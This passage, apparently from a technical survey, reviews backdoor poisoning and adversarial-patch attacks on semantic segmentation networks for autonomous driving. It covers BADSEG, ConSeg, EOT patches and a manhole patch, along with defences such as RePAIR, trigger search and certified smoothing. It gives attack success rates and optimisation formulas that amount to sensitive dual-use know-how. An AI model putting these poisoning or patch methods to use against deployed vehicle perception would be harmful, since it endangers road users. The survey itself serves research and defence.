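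They tested the three versions on DeepLabV3 with Cityscapes images of 1024 × 512 pixels, aiming to make the network label cars as road. The table shows the success rates (%) at different distances, in pixels, between the trigger and the victim when 5% of the training images are poisoned.

| Version | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
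| Nearby trigger | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

Training with nearby triggers produces a backdoor that weakens with distance, but distance barely affects a backdoor trained with random labels. With only 1% of the images poisoned, about 30, the random-label version changed the predictions for 67% of car pixels. mIoU on clean images fell from 73.6% by about one point at most. However, the random labels are easy to notice because they cover nearly a tenth of the label map.

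Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a sheet 841 mm wide and filmed it outdoors. Over 265 frames, the three versions succeeded on 60%, 64% and 64% of car pixels, compared with 72%, 87% and 95% in the digital test with the same share of poisoned data. The printed trigger still worked, but the two refinements lost most of their advantage.

### BADSEG and its six attack types

*Poisoning the Pixels* presents BADSEG, which extends backdoors beyond making objects vanish. The attacker first trains a surrogate network on similar data, then uses it to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity. These options are discrete, so the attacker uses a relaxation that allows gradient descent. The attacker also uses the surrogate to find classes with similar internal features, because a car should be easier to turn into road than into a class with very different features.

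The next table gives results, in per cent, for a ConvNeXt-T network on BDD100K. An unpoisoned network of the same design has a clean mIoU of 63.2%.

| Attack type | Example | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 20% poisoned | Clean mIoU, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | car → person | 89.4 | 93.5 | 62.7 |
| Object to background | car → road | 87.9 | 94.3 | 63.1 |
| Background to object | road → car | 93.5 | 98.4 | 62.6 |
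| Background to background | sidewalk → road | 90.0 | 93.2 | 62.8 |
| Single instance | one chosen car → road | 85.3 | 90.8 | 64.6 |
| Conditional | red cars with the trigger → road | 86.2 | 92.0 | 63.4 |

The background-to-object attack makes the network report a car on empty road in a chosen region. The single-instance attack relabels only the car that carries the trigger. The conditional attack is meant to work only on red cars, but the published scores don't show how often it also relabels cars of other colours that carry the trigger.

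Clean scores fell more on other networks. DeepLabV3 lost two to three points, and PSPNet lost eight to ten in three of the four class-wide attacks. A developer who knew PSPNet's usual score on this dataset would have reason to investigate.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the victim class. It relabeled 94% of car pixels as road, but only 75% of pedestrian pixels, 41% of rider pixels and 1% of train pixels. *Poisoning the Pixels* attributes the failure on trains to their rarity in the data. The headline results use cars or large background regions, so they overstate the danger to pedestrians and cyclists.

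Optimising the trigger seems to have made little difference. For car → road, a logo did slightly better than the chosen circle (94.6% against 94.3%), and a somewhat larger circle did better still. Position had a bigger effect. Moving the trigger from the car's centre to a random place outside the car cut success from 94% to 70% for car → road, but only to 90% for car → person. Large background regions needed several triggers. One trigger changed 49% of sidewalk pixels, and five changed 93%.

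BADSEG also worked on three transformer networks, ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-T, with success rates of 89% to 98%. SAM 2 has no class labels, so the attacker poisons the masks instead. On photographs of chemistry experiments, the trigger caused the model to produce distorted masks, omit masks or add false ones, with success rates of about 91%. The SAM 2 results include no scores on clean images, so they don't show whether the poisoned model still worked normally without the trigger.

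### ConSeg and ordinary objects as triggers

*ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a trigger that belongs in the dataset, such as a motorcycle, because a Hello Kitty picture in hundreds of street scenes looks suspicious. The attacker cuts the object out of one image, pastes it into others with its correct label, and then relabels the victim as the target class.

Relabelling alone conflicts with the context the network has learned. If riders are relabelled as road, the label map has road in places where the usual neighbours of road are missing. ConSeg therefore finds the five classes that most often appear in the same images as the target class and assigns each one to four random pixels inside the victim region. This step changes 20 pixels, compared with 50,000 in the random-label attack.

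With 10% of the training images poisoned, ConSeg's success rates ranged from 94% to almost 100% across six network versions and three datasets. On average, it beat plain relabelling by 14 percentage points and the Influencer attack by 4. Abbasi and colleagues shrank all images to 256 × 256 pixels, and their DeepLabV3+ scored a clean mIoU of only 46% on Cityscapes. Their main results don't include an unpoisoned network, so they don't show how much of that low score is due to the poisoning.

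Other motorcycles, including some from BDD100K, worked as triggers about as well as the original motorcycle, at 94%. This makes the attack easy to carry out, but passing motorcycles could also set it off by accident. A tester could look for such a backdoor by comparing how well the network segments one class in images with and without each of the other classes. Abbasi and colleagues suggested a similar comparison but did not test it.

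### How well the attacks reproduce

Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, reran eight versions of these attacks with 10% of the data poisoned. On Cityscapes, the attacks changed 61% to 97% of victim pixels in DeepLabV3+. Results on other networks and datasets were less consistent:

- On a large SegFormer, the two refined Influencer attacks reached only 26% and 29%. Lan and colleagues had reported 96% and 98% on a small one.
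- On PASCAL VOC, the same two attacks reached 12% and 15% on DeepLabV3+, compared with 98% for both in the original tests on DeepLabV3.
- On ADE20K, none of the five attacks tried exceeded 5%.

The number of poisoned images may explain part of the PASCAL VOC gap. Lan and colleagues used an enlarged training set of 10,582 images, so 10% was more than 1,000. Brosch and Maag describe a set of 1,464, of which 10% is about 146. When Lan and colleagues poisoned a similar number of images, 1% to 2% of their set, the nearby-trigger attack reached 12% to 16%. The percentage of images poisoned is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much data an attacker must supply.

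### Controlling where the data come from

A developer can prevent these attacks by collecting and labeling all the training data in-house. With outside data, the label maps are the best place to look for tampering, because every attack above leaves a mismatch between image and labels, such as a clearly visible car labeled as road. Abbasi and colleagues recommend inspecting the maps before training, but again did not test this.

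If 5% of the images are poisoned and a reviewer always spots the mismatch, a reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen images has a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of missing the attack. If 1% are poisoned, the chance is 37%, and the reviewer needs to check about 300 images to bring it down to 5%.

Automatic checks of the images are less dependable. A classifier that detects unusual frequencies had an AUC of 0.97 for Influencer triggers but 0.55 for ConSeg's pasted objects, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) picks out images whose training loss behaves unusually, then trains the network to forget them. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped widely, and BADSEG attacks still succeeded on 78% to 91% of victim pixels after ABL.

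### Searching for the trigger

A tester who receives a trained network can check it for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Segment Cleanse, which Mao and colleagues published with their attack, adapts a method from image classification. For each possible target class, it uses clean images to optimise a pattern that makes the network switch objects to that class. If an unusually small pattern is enough, the network probably has a backdoor, and the tester retrains it to ignore the pattern.

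Brosch and Maag compared this method with other defences on DeepLabV3+ and Cityscapes. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, that remain after each defence. The last row gives mIoU on clean images, averaged over the eight attacks; an unpoisoned network scores 78.7%.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Segment Cleanse | ABL | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, nearby trigger | 88.6 | 56.4 | 0.4 | 83.9 | 1.2 |
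| Influencer, random labels | 97.4 | 12.4 | 0.9 | 94.6 | 1.0 |
| Object-Free | 60.8 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| BADSEG, car → road | 95.5 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 2.4 |
| BADSEG, car → person | 97.0 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 1.0 |
| BADSEG, road → car | 96.9 | 86.4 | 96.9 | 86.2 | 0.5 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk → road | 96.8 | 97.7 | 37.0 | 92.2 | 7.9 |
| *Mean clean mIoU* | 73.3 | 37.7 | 74.1 | 41.0 | 74.5 |

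Segment Cleanse nearly eliminated four attacks and had little or no effect on three. On SegFormer, it lowered attack success by at most 14 points. A trigger search can provide useful evidence of a backdoor, but a network may still have one even if the search finds nothing.

### Comparing with a separately trained network

A tester can compare the suspect network's score on clean images with that of a second network trained on trusted data. The eight backdoored DeepLabV3+ networks averaged about five points below the unpoisoned one, and the worst backdoored SegFormer scored 48%, compared with 80% without poisoning. But some backdoored networks scored normally, and a low score can have many causes other than a backdoor.

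A tester could also look for a backdoor in the label maps, by running the suspect network and a second network on new footage and checking for places where they repeatedly disagree about the same two classes. This works only if the footage contains the trigger and the second network wasn't trained on the same poisoned data. In their outdoor test, Lan and colleagues used the label maps of a clean DeepLabV3 as the correct labels. Without the trigger, the backdoored networks' maps matched these closely, with an mIoU of about 88%. With the trigger in view, most of the car pixels changed to road. Because the clean network was used for scoring, the experiment doesn't measure how reliably such a comparison would detect an unknown backdoor.

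### Repairing or monitoring a suspect network

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but its results vary widely. With a tenth of the clean training data, it cut the success rate of the basic Influencer attack from 93% to 8% in tests by Lan and colleagues, but left BADSEG attacks with success rates of 49% to 58% in *Poisoning the Pixels*. In Brosch and Maag's tests, fine-tuning also halved DeepLabV3+'s mIoU on clean images. Pruning, which removes the channels that clean images activate least, barely weakened any of the attacks.

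The other three defences in *Poisoning the Pixels* try to flag images that contain a trigger. STRIP checks whether the prediction stays stable when the tester disturbs the image, TeCo compares the effects of different common corruptions, and Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between internal features. Against BADSEG attacks, the three defences had AUCs mostly between 0.43 and 0.61, and the best was 0.66. These methods come from classification, where a trigger changes the whole output. In segmentation, most of the label map stays correct, so the trigger probably has little effect on a score computed over the whole image.

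Brosch and Maag's defence, RePAIR, works pixel by pixel and doesn't retrain the network. It relies on their finding that a backdoor often changes the final label more than the internal features. For a convolutional network, RePAIR compares each pixel's features with the average features of every class. If many pixels labelled road have features typical of cars, it treats a switch from car to road as the likely attack. It then moves those pixels' features back towards the car average and, if necessary, adjusts their car and road scores.

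RePAIR reduced the success rate of every attack on DeepLabV3+ to below 8% and of every attack on SegFormer to below 1%, although SegFormer's mean clean mIoU fell from 75.8% to 72.3%. It was less effective on PASCAL VOC, where one BADSEG attack on DeepLabV3+ still changed 20% of victim pixels. These are the best published results against such a wide range of segmentation backdoors, but they come from the defence's inventors, who did not test it against an attacker who poisons the data to evade RePAIR. RePAIR also has to identify the attacked classes from a pool of unlabelled images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the mismatch it relies on may not appear, so it is probably better suited to monitoring a network in use than to checking one before deployment.

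## Patch attacks, from image files to printed posters

To make an adversarial patch, an attacker searches for a pattern that disrupts an ordinary trained network. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the patch doesn't require tampering with the network's training. The attacker could in principle print it and hang it beside a road.

Researchers test patches by pasting them into image files, placing them on surfaces in a driving simulator, or printing and photographing them. Printed patches have much less effect than those pasted into image files, and most of the published scores come from the pasted ones.

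### Optimising over many views

A pattern fitted to one position in one image tends to fail once the camera moves or the light changes. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues proposed Expectation over Transformation (EOT) for classifiers, which optimises the average result over many random views instead of a single one. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, adapted it to segmentation:

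$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\zeta,\,\eta}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \tilde{x} = g(x,\, \zeta(\delta),\, \eta)$$

Here δ is the patch, x a street image, ζ a random change in brightness, contrast or noise, and η a random position and size. The function g pastes the altered patch into the image. At each step, the attacker samples new random views, sums the gradients of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels and changes the pixel values in that direction. The attacker clips these values only to keep colours within the valid range. Two extra loss terms favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

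Nesti and colleagues also changed the loss, because correctly labelled pixels had too little influence on it, the same problem that stalls plain PGD. They compute one gradient, g_c, over the pixels that are still correct and another, g_w, over those already wrong, leaving out the pixels under the patch:

$$\nabla L = \gamma\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|_2} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|_2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{correct pixels}}{\text{all pixels outside the patch}}$$

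Dividing each gradient by its length means γ alone sets the balance. If 80% of the pixels are still correct, their gradient gets a weight of 0.8. The paper's wording swaps the names of the two groups, but its formula and stated purpose fit this reading. With EOT, the new loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 passes, or nearly six hours.

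### Pasted into image files

Nesti and colleagues attacked three fast networks suited to vehicles, ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, along with the slower PSPNet. They optimised each patch on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested it on all 500 validation images. The patches covered 2%, 4% or 9% of the image. When they used EOT, they varied the patch's size by up to 20% and moved it at most half its width or height from the centre of the image, so the "random" placement was fairly restricted.

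Each cell of the table gives the mIoU in per cent with a random pattern, then with an EOT patch, then with a patch optimised without EOT for one fixed position.

| Network | Clean | 150 × 300 pixels | 200 × 400 pixels | 300 × 600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 70 / 58 / 54 | 67 / 50 / 45 | 60 / 38 / 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 63 / 45 / 39 | 61 / 29 / 21 | 54 / 19 / 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 73 / 65 / 55 | 71 / 59 / 42 | 65 / 45 / 9 |
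| PSPNet | 79 | 76 / 42 / 33 | 73 / 23 / 0 | 67 / 1 / 0 |

The patches without EOT do more damage in every case, since they only have to work in one place. Someone who tested only on image files would therefore conclude that EOT weakens the attack.

The random pattern is the right baseline because any large rectangle lowers the score. Much of that loss seems to be an artefact of scoring. The earlier scores apparently include the pixels the patch covers, which the network can hardly label as the scene behind it. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, a follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), scored only the pixels outside the patch, and ICNet kept 75% with the largest random pattern, compared with 60% under the earlier scoring.

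### On a billboard in a simulator

CARLA is a driving simulator that can render the same street from any viewpoint. Nesti and colleagues fine-tuned the three fast networks on CARLA images and placed a 3.75 × 7.5 m billboard at each of three locations in a virtual town. After optimising a patch, they attached it to the billboard and rendered the scene, so the patch appeared at the angle and size it would have from a passing car.

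They also introduced a scene-specific attack, which aims to disrupt segmentation at one particular street corner. The simulator provides the exact position of the camera and billboard in each training image. The attacker uses these positions to compute how the billboard appears in the image and warps the patch to fit, which replaces the random placement η. Brightness, contrast and noise still vary at random.

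Each cell in the next table gives mIoU in per cent with a random pattern, a patch without EOT, an EOT patch and a scene-specific patch, in that order.

| Network | Billboard 1 | Billboard 2 | Billboard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 51 / 51 / 49 / 48 | 64 / 64 / 61 / 61 | 63 / 63 / 59 / 59 |
| BiSeNet | 44 / 42 / 36 / 31 | 60 / 60 / 58 / 58 | 47 / 46 / 46 / 45 |
| DDRNet | 51 / 50 / 46 / 46 | 62 / 62 / 52 / 49 | 65 / 65 / 58 / 59 |

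Averaged over the nine cases, patches without EOT lowered scores on a billboard by 0.4 points more than a random pattern did, EOT patches by 4.7 and scene-specific patches by 5.7. In the image files, patches with the same number of pixels had lowered these three networks' scores by 19 points without EOT and 13 with it. The most damaging patches in files therefore had almost no effect on a billboard. The size of the drop from files to billboard is harder to interpret, because the networks, the images and the share of the picture that the patch fills all changed as well.

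By mIoU, the scene-specific attack was better than EOT in four cases, equal in four and worse in one, although Nesti and colleagues say it beats EOT in almost all cases. Most of its average advantage comes from BiSeNet at the first billboard and DDRNet at the second. At the third location, the billboard nearly faced the camera, so random shifts and scaling already covered the relevant views.

Exact placement matters far more for a patch lying flat on the road. In *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues designed a patch that resembles a manhole cover and makes a network label the road there as an obstacle, such as a wall or vehicle. It also attacks a second network that estimates distance. The attack uses the CARLA simulator's depth map to calculate where each pixel lies on the ground, then maps the pattern onto the road. On CARLA images set aside for testing, the patch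 changed DDRNet's labels for 96% of the road pixels under it. In an ablation test with random changes in brightness and contrast, the success rate was 97% with this mapping but 1% with random shifts and perspective changes instead.

An EOT patch made with the code of Nesti and colleagues scored only 40% in the same comparison, but the measure puts it at a disadvantage by counting pixels on the patch, which their loss deliberately excludes. When all the mislabelled road is counted, the two attacks perform similarly, with the older EOT patch affecting an area 0.95 times the size of the patch and the manhole 1.02 times.

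Suryanto and colleagues measured the 96% success rate on images they had mapped the patch onto. When they installed the patch as a manhole cover in the CARLA driving simulator and drove a car towards it, success peaked at 75%. They did not test it on a real street.

### Printed and photographed

For a street test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 dashboard-camera images while driving through their city. They optimised an EOT patch for ICNet on these images and printed it as a 1 × 2 m poster. In their example images, the poster changes the labels over a substantial area, whereas a printed random pattern does not. Distant parts of the segmentation map stay the same, and the effect weakens as the camera gets farther from the poster. The paper reports no mIoU for this test.

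The poster had about one-fourteenth the area of the simulated billboard, so its weaker effect can't be attributed to printing and photography alone. Nesti and colleagues also could not run their scene-specific attack outdoors. They describe several difficulties with such tests: the network must already segment the street corner well, traffic makes the work dangerous, large rigid prints are expensive, and the weather changes during the day.

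Kontár and Horváth (2022), in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested a printed patch on a much easier task. They trained a small network to segment cubes, spheres and cylinders in synthetic images, then optimised a patch over many simulated views and lighting conditions. In the example they show, attaching the printed patch to a real cylinder made the network label the cylinder as a cube. They say a proper assessment would need more samples and more complex scenes.

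*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of patch attacks in image files and outdoors, but for object detection rather than segmentation. The patch stays harmless until a trigger appears, such as a traffic cone nearby or coloured light on the patch. With coloured light, an attack on a stop sign succeeded in 72% to 86% of cases in image files, depending on the detector, and in 37% to 49% outdoors. With a cone as the trigger, the success rate against one detector fell from 96% when the cone was within 5 cm of the sign to 52% at 15 to 20 cm.

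SwitchPatch's segmentation results all come from image files. Jiang and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, SegFormer and SETR on Cityscapes and BDD100K, for example to make the network label a traffic sign as "building" only when the trigger was present. They count a success only if the patch produces the intended label both with and without the trigger, and report rates of 88% to 96%. In four of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and scenario, this joint rate is higher than the rate for one of the two conditions alone, which is impossible if all three rates describe the same images, so the exact figures need checking. The outdoor results for detectors give little reason to expect rates above 90% on a street.

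Lan and colleagues measured how well their printed backdoor trigger worked outdoors, but on networks trained to respond to it. The outdoor evidence for ordinary networks shows that a printed patch can change labels, but not how often it does.

### Does the damage stay near the patch?

Rossolini and colleagues conclude that the damage is often confined to the area around the patch. The scores they report still fall a long way. The largest EOT patch, for example, cut ICNet's mIoU outside the patch to 43%. A patch in the middle of a street scene is probably close to many of the distant cars and pedestrians, so even local damage can affect several classes.

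They also divided the same total area between two patches, one in each half of the image. At the largest size, this lowered ICNet's mIoU from 43% to 21% and DDRNet's from 53% to 35%. That fits the idea that patches do local damage, because two patches disturb two neighbourhoods. Against BiSeNet, two patches were less effective than one at the smaller sizes, perhaps because each patch was too small.

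If patches mainly affect their surroundings, removing a chosen class from the whole scene should be difficult. Rossolini and colleagues tried to do so with two patches optimised for each image separately, which is easier than finding one pair that works on every image. The table gives the attacked class's IoU (in per cent) before and after the attack, averaged over 100 attacks. "Nearest class" means the closest other class in the image, as in Metzen and colleagues' attack on pedestrians.

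| Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road → sidewalk | 96 → 81 | 96 → 7 | 97 → 0 |
| Sidewalk → nearest class | 77 → 12 | 78 → 47 | 84 → 8 |
| Pedestrian → nearest class | 48 → 19 | 56 → 30 | 65 → 26 |
| Car → nearest class | 86 → 45 | 86 → 44 | 90 → 30 |

The patches together covered about 9% of the image, but they did not make any network miss pedestrians or cars completely. Rossolini and colleagues argue that if an attack fails on the images it was made for, a universal version cannot work either. Metzen and colleagues' universal noise hid most pedestrian pixels, but it covered the whole image.

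In other networks, an attack can change predictions much farther away. Nakka and Salzmann, whose attack alters static background to relabel vehicles, also tested perturbations at least 150 pixels from any moving object. These still relabeled 47% of the target pixels on PSANet and 23% on PSPNet, compared with 1% on DRN and none on FCN.

They then let the attack choose where to act. It divides the static background into blocks and minimises

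$$\lambda_2\sum_{t}\|M_t\odot\delta\|_2 + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2 + J(\delta)$$

M_t selects block t, and J is low when vehicle pixels are labelled as background and all other pixels keep their own labels. The first term sums the unsquared length of the perturbation in each block, which pushes the perturbation in whole blocks to exactly zero. The attack then keeps the blocks with the largest remaining perturbations and optimises those again. By perturbing only 5% of the static background, it changed 44% of vehicle pixels to background labels on PSANet, 21% on PSPNet and DANet, and 1% on FCN.

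Nakka and Salzmann's experiment doesn't support their inference that a small sticker could make vehicles disappear from a network's output, because they fitted each perturbation to a single image file, without the random views used in EOT. Nesti and colleagues' patches made without EOT had almost no effect once a simulator rendered them.

A test closer to an ordinary patch gives the same ranking of networks. Nakka and Salzmann put one universal pattern at the centre of every image, covering 9% of it and changing pixel values by up to 30% of their range. It changed 90% of the labels on PSANet and 83% on PSPNet, but only 18% on FCN. Nesti and colleagues' largest EOT patch also reduced PSPNet to an mIoU of 1%. Confined damage therefore seems to be a property of the fast networks that Rossolini and colleagues studied, and testers cannot assume it for a network that pools or attends across the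 whole scene. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues have since built a benchmark for such local disturbances (*Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*).

Even when a patch affects distant pixels, it can't set all their labels independently. In one example from Kontár and Horváth, a patch of 2 × 2 pixels changed 7,461 labels. Such a patch has 12 colour values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^96 possible patches. That is fewer than the number of ways to label 23 pixels with 19 classes, so patches of this size can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible label maps for the affected region.

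Kontár and Horváth argue for the same limit by counting the linear pieces that make up the network's function. They assume that each piece can produce only one label map, which is doubtful because two linear class scores can cross within a piece. The simple count above doesn't need that assumption. As they acknowledge, neither argument identifies which maps are impossible, and an attacker may need to produce only one map.

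### One patch, one network

An attacker in the street usually won't know which network a car runs. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) made a 200 × 200 pixel patch for each of seven networks and tried every patch on every network. All the tests used Cityscapes image files. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

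| Network | Random patch | Its own patch | Most damaging patch made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 86.5 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 73.2 | 86.1 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 79.1 | 89.8 |
| ICNet | 65.6 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4 | 29.9 | 68.4 |
| SegFormer | 81.2 | 44.9 | 81.0 |

No patch lowered another network's score by more than about a quarter of a point. Even the three PIDNets, which are different sizes of the same design, were not vulnerable to each other's patches. However, Shekhar and colleagues did not try to make the patches transfer. They optimised each one on a single network and name patches that work on several as their next goal. Song and colleagues' results with perturbations over the whole image suggest that an attack built for transfer could do considerably better.

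Making each patch requires the gradients of the target network, although Shekhar and colleagues call their attack black-box. Their version of EOT is also weaker than the usual one, because it scales, crops and flips the street image but then pastes the unaltered patch in the centre, always at the same size and facing the camera. They consider this more realistic because they think the patch should work in its standard form. But a printed patch changes size, angle and brightness along with the rest of the scene, so good results on new images here are weak evidence of how it would work in print.

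In the example images, the patches for convolutional networks mainly changed nearby labels, while SegFormer's patch made the network label sky and vegetation far from the patch as building. This agrees with the results for PSPNet and PSANet.

### Detecting a patch

A network under attack may show unusual internal activity even when its label map looks plausible. At each layer, Nakka and Salzmann's detector measures the distance between the features at each location and the average features of the closest class. A small classifier combines these distances to estimate whether the attack has changed each pixel's label. This locates the affected pixels rather than the patch, which is useful when the two are far apart.

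For the universal pattern at the centre of the image, the detector had an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for recognising attacked images on four networks, and 0.89 to 0.98 for finding the affected pixels. For perturbations whose location is selected by the attack, the AUC was 0.87 to 1.00 for images and 0.82 to 0.94 for pixels. An older method, which checks whether overlapping crops of an image get consistent labels, scored only 0.50 to 0.71 on these two kinds of attack. The tests used image files, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

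Rossolini and colleagues designed a patch detector for use while driving. At one layer of the network, it compares the strongest activation at each location with the mean and spread on clean images. It adds up the values above a threshold and raises an alarm if the total is too high. They report that it detects patches about as well as HyperNeuron, the method it builds on, with much less delay. The alarm applies to the whole image, so the car must still respond without a reliable label map. Certified defences are instead designed to prove that no patch up to a given size can change a label.

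### From wrong labels to wrong driving

mIoU doesn't measure how an attack changes a car's driving. A full driving system usually also tracks objects over several frames, combines sensors and plans a path, and each of these steps may correct a segmentation error or pass it on. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that false sidewalk in the middle of a road could cause emergency braking, and Suryanto and colleagues suggest that a false obstacle could make a car stop or change its path. Neither study tested this by connecting its network to a planner.

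Evidence from other driving tasks is mixed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a study by a different Wang and colleagues, in which attacks that made a perception component miss more than 70% of objects could still fail to affect the complete system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites work by Sato and colleagues, whose patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

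Nguyen and colleagues ran their own tests on small cars moving at 1 to 2 m/s. Each car uses a single network to turn the camera image into a steering target and has no second sensor to check it against. False lane lines from a projector caused large steering errors. These cars have little to filter out mistakes, so the result doesn't apply to a system that checks a camera's output against earlier frames or a laser scanner.

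A successful patch could still be harmless if it takes effect too late. In Suryanto and colleagues' simulated approach, the manhole began to affect segmentation when it was 2.2 m away. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.16 seconds, or about five frames at 30 frames per second. A tracker that requires several consistent frames might never report the obstacle, while a system that brakes on a single frame would react too late to stop before the manhole.

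## Robustness certificates

Testing a network against attacks gives only an upper bound on its worst-case score, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving, either with certainty or with a stated chance of error, that no attack within a given budget can change a pixel's predicted label.

A certificate can prove that a prediction is stable even when the prediction is wrong. If a network labels a pedestrian as road, for example, the certificate may prove only that the network will keep doing so. Certified accuracy, the share of pixels that are both certified and correct, is therefore the more useful figure.

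Exact verification tools, which track every possible input through the network layer by layer, don't scale to semantic segmentation. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that even the leading competition for such tools includes only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. Methods for full-size networks prove less, but they can run on street scenes.

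### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for classifiers in 2019, replaces a single prediction with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most frequent class. If the attack is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and attacked images are hard to tell apart, so the vote can't change much. If a class has probability p under noise, an attack δ can lower that probability at most to

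$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class keeps its majority while this value exceeds 1/2, which gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), an l2 budget. More noise extends the radius but makes the copies harder to segment.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted this to segmentation as SegCertify. If all pixels had to be certified together, a single unstable one would ruin the result for the whole image. SegCertify instead sets a threshold τ and abstains on every pixel for which it can't show that p > τ. The remaining pixels all share the radius

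$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

It guesses each pixel's class from 10 noisy copies, then counts the votes for that class on a fresh set, usually of 100.

### One pixel, from votes to radius

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, and the network labels a pixel as road in 98 of 100 copies. The share of 0.98 is only an estimate of p. If p were 0.75, the chance of 98 or more road labels would be 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

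For a single pixel and a permitted error of 0.001, 89 votes would be enough. But a full-size Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, so testing each at 0.001 could produce about 2,000 false certificates. Dividing 0.001 by the number of pixels lowers the limit for each pixel to 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The pixel with 98 votes still passes, with a radius of 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.169. A pixel with 97 votes fails because its chance, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, is above the limit.

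SegCertify uses a less conservative rule, the Holm correction. It starts with the pixels that have the strongest evidence and divides 0.001 only by the number of pixels that have not yet passed. Once 78% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough. The chance of any false certificate in the image is at most 0.001.

Raising τ to 0.95 extends the radius to 0.41, but 100 copies are then too few, because all 100 would agree with probability 0.6% even if p were 0.95. Certifying the first pixel would take at least 419 copies, all voting for the same class, and Fischer and colleagues used 500.

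The SegCertify paper states that the output at a certified pixel stays the same under attack, but its proof shows only that the majority class stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model labels a pixel road with probability 0.80 when random noise is added to the clean image. An attack at the edge of the certified radius could lower that probability to 0.57. Road would still be the majority class, so the attacker can't change the label to pedestrian, but SegCertify would abstain and output "unknown" because the probability is below the threshold.

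### What SegCertify achieves

Fischer and colleagues trained an HRNetV2, a convolutional network, with noise of σ = 0.25 and tested it on 100 Cityscapes images. In some runs, they shrank the noisy copies before segmentation and enlarged the result afterwards, but the certificate still applies to the full-size image. The mIoU columns are for unattacked images, and shares are percentages.

| Scale | σ | Radius | Certified accuracy | Abstentions | mIoU | mIoU of ordinary network | Time per image |
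|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88 | 11 | 59 | 81 | 93 s |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34 | 40 | 6 | 81 | 92 s |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86 | 10 | 54 | 76 | 76 s |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77 | 20 | 38 | 60 | 230 s |

Shrinking the noisy copies averages out much of the noise, which is why the half-size run works and the full-size run fails. Most of the loss in mIoU comes from training with noise. At full size, the network trained this way scored only 57% on clean images, before any voting.

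Results were much worse on Pascal Context, a set of photographs with 59 classes. At a radius of 0.17, the best certified accuracy was 55%, with an mIoU of 22%. At 0.52, the only run had a certified accuracy of 26% and an mIoU of 1%.

SegCertify also works on 3D points. On computer models of objects, scaled so that the farthest point lies at distance 1 from the centre, it certified and correctly labelled 62% of points at a radius of 0.17. An ordinary network labelled 90% correctly, but without a certificate. The radius limits the combined movement of all 2,048 points, and the certificate doesn't cover attacks that add or remove points.

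### Covering the image in strips

A certified l2 radius is no use against a sticker, which can completely change a small region of the image. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the patch fits inside a rectangle of known maximum size. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, has two versions.

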